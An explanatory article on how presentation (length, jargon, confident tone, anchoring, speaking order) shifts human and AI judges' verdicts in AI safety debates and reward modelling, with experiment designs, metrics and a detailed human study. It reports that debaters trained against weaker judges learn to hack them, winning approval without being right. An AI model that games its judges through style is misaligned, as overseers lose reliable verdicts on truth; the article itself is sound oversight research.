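# How presentation sways human and AI judges of debates, apart from correctness

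## What is presentation, and how is its effect on a verdict measured?

In an AI safety debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work, in the hope that honest answers would win. But verdicts can also respond to presentation features, which are properties of an argument's delivery that can change while its claims, evidence and reasoning stay the same. Examples are length, formatting, confidence, tone, signs of authority, jargon and speaking order.

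In an invented example, a judge who has not read a short story must decide why its pilot turned back. The true answer is that the ship was leaking fuel, and the false one is that the pilot lost his nerve.

| | Plain | Polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | The ship was leaking fuel. The pilot checks the gauge twice before he turns. | The text leaves no doubt: the ship was leaking fuel. Notice that the pilot checks the gauge not once but twice before he turns. |
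| False answer | The pilot was afraid. His hands shake before he turns. | The text leaves no doubt: the pilot was afraid. Notice that his hands, steady until now, shake before he turns. |

Suppose the story does contain the gauge and the hands as described. If both answers are written plainly, a judge may lean towards the leak, since fear alone does not explain checking a gauge twice. The same judge may switch to the false answer if only that one is polished. Polishing only the true answer makes the judge more likely to be right, but for an equally poor reason. An experiment that polished only true answers would make polish seem to help judges find the truth.

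A rewrite meant to change only an answer's style can easily add evidence too, as happens even in this small example. The phrase "steady until now" introduces a new fact about the hands, so the polished false answer gains a little evidence as well as style.

### Debate, consultancy and preference judging

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving one debater the true answer (the correct side) and the other a false one (the wrong side), which lets them check each verdict against a known answer.

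Debate is usually compared with consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge question a single adviser who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on human ratings.

RLHF relies on preference judging. Annotators choose the better of the candidate answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly with the reward model. This process doesn't require anyone to argue against a bad answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that such preferences can reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the annotator's own views. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward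 Stronger Models* (2026) directly compares three sources of training reward: debate, consultancy, and a judge who sees only the answer.

In all of these set-ups, the judge's decision becomes the reward, and reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a reward more likely. Suppose debaters win 54 debates in 100 when they open with "the text leaves no doubt" and 50 when they open plainly. Training will strengthen the phrase for true and false answers alike, even if the debater has no intent to deceive, because the reward contains no separate term for truth. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

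Debaters are already being trained on judges' verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a weaker model as the judge and keeps it fixed throughout training. The paper acknowledges that debaters can hack such a judge, meaning they can win its approval without being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Best-of-N selection can stand in for training and takes less compute. The debater generates N arguments, a model picks the most persuasive, and the debater uses that one.

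### The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues rest the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, an opponent can expose a debater's lies, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday, and every move is a claim that the other can check and answer. One agent proposes Bali, the other objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

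Polished wording gives an opponent much less to refute than a false statement does. "The text leaves no doubt" is hardly a lie about the story. An opponent can call it empty, but that uses up words, and the judge must then actually discount it. A presentation effect can therefore survive a debate in which every false statement is refuted. "AI safety via debate" (2018) recognized part of this danger. It expressed the hope that debaters would convince the judge by revealing subtle arguments and not by "misleading salesmanship", and it suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side exposes it. It also predicted that skilled debaters would exploit belief bias, the tendency to grade an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

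Their own first experiment could not test for any of this. The debaters took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that was an image classifier, and a pixel has no tone or length. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Style also cannot matter in the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), where debaters reveal true features of the world to a judge who updates correctly on each one. In their informal discussion, though, Kovařík and Carey warn that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on vague questions, and they propose grading a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

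Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that extends the abilities of a judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out, but makes things worse for a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed. They suspect, as an intuition, that debate fails below some threshold of judging ability. Presentation effects may be hard to correct by majority vote because judges may share them. A vote among ten judges removes most errors if the errors are unrelated, but not an error that all ten make because they like a confident tone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that juries of diverse judges may reduce.

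### The standard experiment: a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues imitated a judge who knows less than the debaters by hiding a text from the judge. The texts were science fiction stories of several thousand words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The researchers kept only hard questions, which every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. The judge chose between the correct answer and the "best distractor", the false option that readers found most tempting. Judges can't guess the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%.

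Their debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. The judge stated a probability after every round and lost a small number of points for continuing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and fixed the number of rounds at three. Each debater wrote at most 150 words per round and a consultant at most 300, so both protocols gave the judge up to 900 words. They set the limits partly because the model judges had favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones.

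The judge sees the story directly only through quotes. In Khan and colleagues' version, debaters mark passages as quotes, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program labels matches "verified" and everything else "unverified", and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. Without such a check, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a plot to support it. The check confirms only that the words occur in the story, so the opponent has to point out when a quote is irrelevant to the question or when the next sentence reverses it.

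Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge did best with quotes alone, worse with both quotes and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The debaters' prose therefore helped the wrong side in a way that the quotes did not. Its style may be the reason, but the debaters also interpret the evidence in their prose, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

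### Where presentation ends and content begins

One way to test whether a change to an argument is only presentation is to list the argument's claims, its evidence and the steps that connect them, before and after the change. If the lists are the same, the change was one of presentation. Bold type, a more confident tone and speaking first clearly count as presentation. An apt example is harder to classify, because it may add a new fact, which is evidence, or only make an existing step easier to understand. Clear structure adds no claims, but it can help a judge find the weak step in an argument. Presentation can therefore improve verdicts, and only checking them against the true answer will show whether a given feature improves or worsens them.

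The selection of claims is also hard to separate from presentation, because an advocate chooses claims, framing and order together. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. By the test above, the choice of claims belongs to content, while framing and order belong mostly to presentation.

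The four interventions that Liu and colleagues applied to debates about detective stories show that presentation and content can be hard to separate in practice. The jargon condition changed the wording, the anchoring condition moved information to a different place, and the verbosity condition required an additional supporting reason. The fourth condition inserted logical fallacies, which alters the reasoning itself and so counts as content here. A figure pooled over all four therefore does not measure presentation alone.

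Observing real debates does not establish the effect of presentation either. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) studied 118 Oxford-style debates in which the audience picked the winner. Linguistic features alone predicted the winner 66% of the time, and a model that added the strength of the topics discussed reached 74%. The 66% does not show that style caused the wins. The study also found that some linguistic features go with strong arguments, so the wording may predict winners because the content is better. Measuring the effect of a presentation feature requires changing it on purpose, ideally through a counterfactual rewrite, a version of the text that differs only in that feature.

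### Accuracy, win rate, verdict shift, flip rate and Elo

Suppose A and B debate 100 questions before the same judge, and each argues for the correct answer on 50 of them. Someone then polishes A's text without changing its content and reruns the debates.

| | A plain | A polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wins when holding the true answer | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| A wins when holding the false answer | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
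| A's win rate | 60% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Win rate is the share of verdicts that go to a given debater, whether or not its answer is true. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the true answer. With plain text, the correct verdicts are the 40 debates A wins with the truth and the 30 B wins with the truth. Polishing A's text raises A's win rate by ten points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because it adds five right verdicts and five wrong ones. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would miss this effect, and a training process that rewarded wins would teach A to polish its text in every debate.

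The verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chooses a side when that side gains the feature. Here it is +10. The flip rate is the share of individual debates in which the verdict changes in either direction. If 14 of 100 debates moved to A and 4 moved away, the verdict shift would still be +10, but the flip rate would be 18%. Measuring flips requires one judge to decide the same debate twice, with and without the feature. A language model can do this with no memory of the first reading, but some of its verdicts may change even when the debate is unchanged, and those chance flips need to be subtracted. People remember, so Liu and colleagues showed each participant only one debate and compared groups.

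Reviewing judges' mistakes afterwards can't replace a comparison, because it misses every debate that the correct side won through style. Michael and colleagues, for example, tagged 8% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, about two debates, as cases where rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge.

Elo, the rating system from chess, turns win rates against many opponents into a single score for each debater. If E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings, the first debater's expected win rate is

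1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points and 70% to a lead of about 147, so polish raised A's rating by roughly 77 Elo points. Elo can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so Khan and colleagues used it to measure persuasiveness. They then computed separate ratings for each debater when arguing the correct side and the wrong side. The gap between those ratings measures how much arguing the correct side helps a debater.

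### Why eight points near 50% differ from eight points near 90%

Percentage points show how many verdicts a feature changed, but they are a poor measure of the strength of its effect, because a side that already wins nine debates in ten has few left to gain. Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.20 at 90% and about 3.89 at 98%. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Elo uses the same scale in different units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 Elo points.

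| Side's win rate before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 58% | +8 | +0.32 |
| 90% | 98% | +8 | +1.69 |
| 90% | 82% | −8 | −0.68 |
| 90% | 92.6% | +2.6 | +0.32 |
| 90% | 86.7% | −3.3 | −0.32 |

In log-odds, going from 90% to 98% is about five times as large a change as going from 50% to 58%. So a feature that moves an evenly balanced judge by eight points should move a judge at 90% by only about three. Eight extra wrong verdicts in a hundred do the same damage whatever the starting point, so percentage points are the right unit for measuring harm. Log-odds are the right unit for applying an effect found in one experiment to another with a different baseline.

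Liu and colleagues use both scales. They code each debate X = +1 if side A received the intervention, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did, and fit the model

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX.

Here α is the judges' baseline leaning towards A and β is the push. They report the result in percentage points, as half the difference between the predicted probability of choosing A when A has the feature and when B has it. Their pooled estimate is 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the two sides start level, this equals a β of about 0.35 in log-odds. They applied each intervention to the correct side in some debates and to the wrong side in others, so the estimate does not depend on the correct side happening to be more polished.

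The conversion assumes that the push acts equally on every debate, which is rarely exactly true. An accuracy of 90% might mean that the judge has a 90% chance of being right in every debate, or that the evidence is decisive in 80 debates out of 100 and the judge is guessing in the other 20. A push of 0.32 towards the correct side adds 2.6 points in the first case but only 1.6 in the second, because it doesn't change the verdicts in the 80 decisive debates. Presentation can therefore have more room to affect verdicts in one experiment than in another with the same average accuracy.

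## How can an experiment change style and keep the argument the same?

Good debaters write better arguments and often longer ones, so comparing long arguments with short ones partly compares strong debaters with weak ones. Suppose a strong debater faces a weak one in each of 100 debates, and the judge ignores length. The strong debater wins 70 of them. If strong debaters write at length in 80 of the debates and weak debaters in only 20, long arguments win 62% of the time and short ones 38%, a 24-point gap that length did not cause.

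Real collections of verdicts have the same problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple predictors only the surface form of two competing answers. In five public collections, the predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the verdicts, compared with about half for guessing. The better answers may happen to look different, or the judges may have favored them for their looks, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Choosing pairs by length does not reliably fix this. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, controls for length by keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. In the resulting pairs, the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time, so a judge that prefers shorter answers would look better than it is.

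### Six versions of one debate

Counterfactual rewriting separates style from quality by changing the style of an existing argument. The experimenter picks one feature, defines it, and asks a model to rewrite one side's turns to add that feature and change nothing else. Someone checks that the claims and evidence are unchanged. Judges then see the debate with the correct side rewritten, with the wrong side rewritten, and with neither rewritten, each in both speaking orders. These invented results show why all six versions are useful.

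| Judge accuracy | Correct side speaks first | Correct side speaks second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side polished | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| Correct side polished | 84% | 72% | 78% |
| Wrong side polished | 71% | 57% | 64% |

The verdict shift is half the difference between 78% and 64%, or 7 points. An experimenter who compared a polished correct side speaking first with a plain one speaking second would have attributed 22 points to polish, though most of them come from speaking order. Polish adds 8 points for the correct side but only 6 for the wrong side. A larger gap between these gains would suggest that polish makes good arguments easier to follow as well as more attractive.

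Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a shorter version of this procedure to test judge models on twelve features, seven of them stylistic, such as length, formatting and assertiveness. They started with pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked, 500 pairs for each feature. For the stylistic features, the model Gemini-2.0-Flash weakened or removed the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. Except when testing length, they excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

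Since the style always favours the worse answer, this benchmark can show that style overturns correct verdicts, but not whether style on the correct side would have helped. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

verdicts that were correct before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were correct before it.

Pooled over all twelve features, the rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate counts only verdicts that became wrong. In 4,504 cases, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by more than 21. Much of Claude's 10.2% may therefore come from inconsistent judging, and little of it from the features.

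### One argument in three styles

Suppose the debater arguing for a fuel leak in the pilot story had written, "The ship was probably leaking fuel. The pilot checks the gauge twice before he turns." A model might rewrite it in these ways.

| Rewrite | Text | Content that leaks in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | The ship was leaking fuel. The pilot checks the gauge twice before he turns, and that settles it. | "Probably" has gone, and the last words rule out every other explanation. |
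| Jargon | The evidence indicates a probable propellant-containment failure. The pilot performs a redundant instrument verification before reversing course. | The leak is now in the tank, and the second look at the gauge sounds like routine. |
| Longer | The ship was probably leaking fuel. The pilot checks the gauge twice before he turns, and a man who liked the first reading would not need a second. | The last clause supplies a missing step in the reasoning. |

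The jargon version may weaken the argument, because a routine check is no sign of alarm. Removing "probably" does not change which answer is true, but it makes the evidence sound stronger than the debater first said. A judge who relies on the stronger wording is responding to a claim about the evidence, which is false if the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues count removing a hedge, dropping a condition or adding an unsupported intensifier as a change in the strength of a claim. An experimenter can keep every hedge and vary only the sentences around the claims, which gives a milder rewrite and a narrower test of confidence.

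Length is the hardest of the three to isolate. In Liu and colleagues' sample for their verbose condition, the original argument connects a suspect to a garden through muddy footprints. The longer version adds a broken latch and a sighting of the suspect near the gate, which also makes the argument better. Padding that only repeats the original would avoid this problem, but few debaters would write it. Careful readers also disagree about when added detail changes the content of an argument. In Chen and colleagues' study, about one in three competent readers held that making a reference more precise changes the claim.

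Rewriters also need to leave quotations alone, because one altered word would cost the side a verified quote.

### Checking that the argument survived

Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge each rewritten pair, and they discarded the pairs in which it no longer agreed with the original human ranking. Of the 500 pairs rewritten for length, 291 remained. In one discarded pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you". The rewriter was supposed to add attractive formatting to the worse reply, but it produced a guide to productive argument that was more useful than the better reply. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the roughly 2,400 style rewrites that had passed. They found that 95 had the intended feature and stayed faithful to the original content, and that 97 preserved the original order of quality.

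The automatic filter is a weaker safeguard than those figures suggest. It tests only whether the better answer is still better, so a rewrite can add a new reason to the worse answer and pass if that answer remains worse. The filter is also a judge model, so it discards pairs when formatting or length sways its verdict, and the benchmark may lose the cases where style has the strongest effect. Older rewrites that researchers reuse can change content too. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites designed to add rich formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

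Chen and colleagues used stricter controls in their study of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided whether each type of edit should change the verdict. The models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families, whereas Zhou and colleagues used Gemini models for both rewriting and filtering. Chen and colleagues' seven judge models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that altered how far a claim went. A judge that ignored the text would score perfectly on harmless edits, so a test of style also needs edits to substance.

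To check that a rewrite left quality unchanged, an experiment can use an equivalence test, which requires the data to show that any difference in quality is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Simply failing to find a difference is weaker evidence, since a small group of raters may miss one. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies an equivalence test to cues that a template adds without changing the body of the answer. For four kinds of cue, including signs of authority and popularity, human ratings of quality moved by less than 0.30 points. The versions of those cues meant to lower scores reduced the judge model's scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points.

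### A baseline for rewording itself

An experiment may need a paraphrased text as a baseline as well as the original, because any rewording changes some verdicts. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase, the 14.9% would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

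They recommend paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the edit under study. On one task, a small model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of the text altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. They reanalysed an earlier medical study of gender and writing style with matched paraphrases as the control, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for an exclamatory, emphatic style and all on the smaller of two models. Rerunning the same prompt to measure chance variation was a weaker control. Of 14 effects that exceeded chance variation, 12 did not survive the comparison with paraphrases.

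Counting flips can also hide a real effect. Yang and colleagues swapped gender in short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But when they coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1 and fitted a regression, a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. The model was usually so sure of its answer that a consistent shift in the odds rarely changed it. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of coding for debates, and an experimenter whose judge model reports probabilities could apply it to those instead of to verdicts. Paraphrases can also alter meaning, which makes the paraphrase control too strict and may hide a real effect.

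### RATE and the rewriter's own habits

A rewriting model tends to make certain changes whatever it is asked to do. GPT-4o, for example, corrects spelling mistakes when told to change only a text's sentiment. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels out such changes when measuring what a reward model rewards. It rewrites the text twice and compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

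Let R be the reward model's score, y a text that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) a second rewrite that puts it back. The two estimates of the feature's effect are

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For texts that start without the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and RATE again subtracts the score without the feature from the score with it. RATE then averages the differences over all the texts. The rewriter's habits cancel if each score is f(feature) + g(everything else the rewriter changes). The single-rewrite estimate compares the original's g with the rewritten text's g, so it includes the effect of the corrected spelling on the score. In RATE, both texts have been through the rewriter, so their g terms are equal on average and subtracting the scores leaves f(1) − f(0).

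Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score. The effect should be zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate therefore attributes a loss of 2.0 points to the vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, correctly gives zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as they added more errors, but RATE stayed close to zero.

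RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model asked to lengthen an argument tends to add reasons, and one asked to shorten it tends to drop them, so RATE would count the value of the reasons as an effect of length. Across several reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than by comparing long and short answers directly, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the direct comparison. Even these smaller estimates may be too high if added reasons raise the score.

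One of their printed examples, an answer about the advantages of solid-state drives, shows both the benefit and the limit of rewriting twice. The original has the entry "Smaller form factors available". After the model lengthened the answer and then shortened it, the entry explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices. The original scored 0.134, the long version 0.174 and the reshortened one 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the long version with the original, puts the gain from length at 0.040. RATE compares the long version with the reshortened one and puts it at 0.010. Most of the increase in score remained after the shortening, so it probably came from the rewriter's tidying and extra detail.

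An experimenter can apply this idea to debates by passing the plain version of a turn through the rewriter too, so judges compare two rewritten texts. This removes the effect of the model's spelling and formatting habits from the comparison, but not the effect of any new argument the model adds to only one version.

### Cues outside the text

An experimenter can change some presentation features without rewriting the text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judge models compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program. They kept the texts fixed, randomized their order, and varied only the labels: none, the true source, the sources swapped, an uninformative badge that looked credible, or swapped labels that they later corrected. Any systematic difference in judgments between these conditions must therefore come from the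 labels. This method also works for speaking order, but not for tone, jargon or length, which are part of the text.

### Screened rewrites, few stories and silent opponents

An experimenter who discards the rewrites that had no effect will overestimate what a typical rewrite does. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six judge models moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. They then tested people, not those six models, so the screening alone cannot have produced the 8.6-point shift they found. But they measured that shift on rewrites picked for their effect on models. The screening may also favour rewrites that accidentally add evidence, since new evidence is a good way to move a judge.

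All 68 of their debates came from four stories. The 17 debates about a stolen diamond necklace share the same clues and suspects, so they aren't 17 independent trials. Chen and colleagues account for this kind of dependence by repeatedly resampling the original items with replacement, recomputing the result each time, and using the spread of results as the uncertainty. They don't resample individual edits, because edits to the same item share its content. With only four stories, even 369 judges can't tell us much about how the effect would vary in other stories.

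Most of the tests in this section also contain no debate, because a judge model compares two finished answers and neither author can reply. Liu and colleagues used debates, but they rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged, so no opponent could object that the jargon was empty. Regenerating the opponent's replies would allow that objection but would also introduce new content. The experiment would then measure how style affects the whole exchange, and it would need many transcripts per story to average out the random differences between them.

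| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare existing arguments with and without the feature | The feature is more common among winners | Whether it causes wins |
| Add style to the wrong answer only | Style can overturn correct verdicts | Whether it helps the correct side as much |
| Rewrite each side in turn, in both orders, with matched paraphrases | The rewrite moves verdicts towards the side that has it, by a measured amount | Whether leaked content did part of the work |
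| RATE | The feature changes a score, apart from rewriting habits that are the same in both directions | Changes that go one way, such as added reasons |
| Change the label and keep the text | The label moves verdicts | The effect of style within the text |
| Rewrite one side and regenerate the replies | Style wins debates against an opponent who can respond | How much of the gain comes from the judge's reaction and how much from changed replies |

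## Do people judging AI debates favour the better-presented side?

People favoured the better-presented side in the one experiment that has tested this directly. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to each read one debate between two language models about a crime and say which side was accusing the real culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had manipulated one side's arguments, and 59% of the 297 people who read those debates chose the manipulated side. If the manipulation had no effect, about half would have chosen that side, because each side was manipulated equally often. It is less clear how much of the nine-point difference came from presentation, since some of the manipulations also changed what the debater argued.

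### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The debates came from four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a wealthy hostess's bed during a cocktail party. Fiona Duncan stole it, and the clue is the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. The wrong side accuses Colonel Barrow, a clumsy guest in a baggy suit with large pockets. For each story, the researchers had the wrong side accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website suspected most.

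The debaters had the whole story, but the judges saw only the debate. The debaters took turns, speaking three times each. In their first speeches they recounted facts that suited their side without accusing anyone, in their second they made their accusations, and in their third they gave rebuttals. The researchers told them to interpret the evidence as they liked but not to invent any.

Each story had one plain debate. To make a manipulated version, the researchers regenerated one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other four speeches alone. They used four manipulations:

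- **Anchoring.** The debater picks one reason from its case, treats it as the reference point for everything that follows, and returns to it at the end.
- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language. In the researchers' example, a slip in a witness's story becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Fallacies.** The debater reasons badly in one of seven ways, such as presenting only two possibilities when there are more, or attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
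- **Verbosity.** The debater gives a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Each manipulation appeared on the correct side in two debates per story and on the wrong side in two more. Including the plain debate, there were 17 debates per story and 68 in all.

The judges were online participants from 35 countries. They earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the real culprit. They had to open the speeches in order and wait a minimum time before moving on. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two who could not say what the story was about and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. That left four or five judges for a typical manipulated debate and about 18 for each plain one.

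### The pooled shift of 8.6 points

Side A always spoke first. It accused the culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose side A | Share predicted by the regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |

The regression models the log-odds of choosing A as α + βX, where X is +1 when A is manipulated and −1 when B is. The fitted values are α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which give a 69.3% chance of choosing A when A is manipulated (log-odds 0.814) and a 52.0% chance when B is (log-odds 0.082). The verdict shift towards the manipulated side is half the difference, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

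The plain debates fit this picture poorly. Judges chose side A in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when side A used manipulation. Manipulation by the first speaker therefore brought no visible gain, while manipulation by the second speaker cost side A 21 points. The changes for the manipulating side, −4 and +21 points, average the same 8.6. Perhaps manipulation only helps the side that speaks second, which may have more ground to make up. But with 72 judges, chance could easily move the plain figure by ten points either way, so it may just have come out high. The evidence is much stronger for a difference between manipulation by A and manipulation by B than for a gain of 8.6 points over plain arguments on each side.

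All four manipulations moved judges in the expected direction, though none of the separate effects was statistically significant.

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 72 | +11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | +9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Jargon | 75 | +7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
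| Fallacies | 76 | +7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |

With about 75 judges per manipulation, a shift had to reach roughly 11 points to be significant. Correcting for the four tests raises the smallest p-value from .052 to .209. A test for any difference among the four manipulations gave p = .956, so the data can't rank them. Verbosity looks strongest in this sample, but that may be chance.

### Few judges noticed the manipulation

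After giving their verdicts, the judges rated how noticeable biased debating behaviour was, with "bias" defined to include style and presentation. Some bias was reported by 55% of those who read a manipulated debate and 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the type of manipulation. Verbosity was identified most often, 21% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the other types.

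The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). They may have seen through the manipulation and discounted it. They were asked the question after giving their verdict, though, so they may instead have called a side biased because they had just rejected its case. Either explanation could account for the difference.

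Identifying the manipulated side also didn't make judges more accurate. Those who identified it were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. One would expect this if they just trusted the manipulated side less, since that side was correct about half the time. To be more accurate, a judge has to evaluate the argument separately from its style.

Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side, though the interval for that figure only just excludes no effect. Judges who gave either of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

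### Judges who cited physical evidence

Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 judges. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards this kind of evidence might help, but note that the stories differed in difficulty.

The breakdown by story makes the suggestion look weaker. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, against 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 had relied on the colonel's pockets and his chance to take the necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, the judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63% against 76%. Only three of the 56 judges who relied on physical evidence came from the remaining two stories, which were also the hardest. So most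 of the advantage comes from the necklace mystery, where the heel marks happened to be the decisive clue.

Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the manipulation either. Where one side was manipulated, 69% of the judges who relied on physical evidence chose that side, compared with 62% of all the judges who explained their verdicts. Only the judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in someone's account seemed more resistant, with two of the eight choosing the manipulated side. All eight had read the quarterback debates, the easiest of the four, so this is weak evidence of resistance.

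### How much of the shift is presentation?

The pooled figure probably overstates the effect of presentation, because the verbose version of an argument also contains a real extra reason. In the necklace story, one judge chose the side that accused the colonel, citing his "baggy suit with large pockets". That side had the verbose version, and in the researchers' materials the pockets are part of the extra reason for suspecting him. This judge may well have been persuaded by the pockets rather than the length of the speech.

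The fallacies are harder to classify as presentation or content. Judges who spotted the bad reasoning should have moved away from it, which would lower the pooled figure. Others may have missed it and accepted a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, which is a mistake about content.

Without those two manipulations, the jargon and anchoring estimates average about 8 points, with a rough 95% interval from just above 0 to 16 if the two are treated as independent. The effect is about as large as before, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Jargon comes closest to pure presentation, since anchoring also changes how the debater organizes its case, and the jargon estimate of 7.2 points is compatible with no effect.

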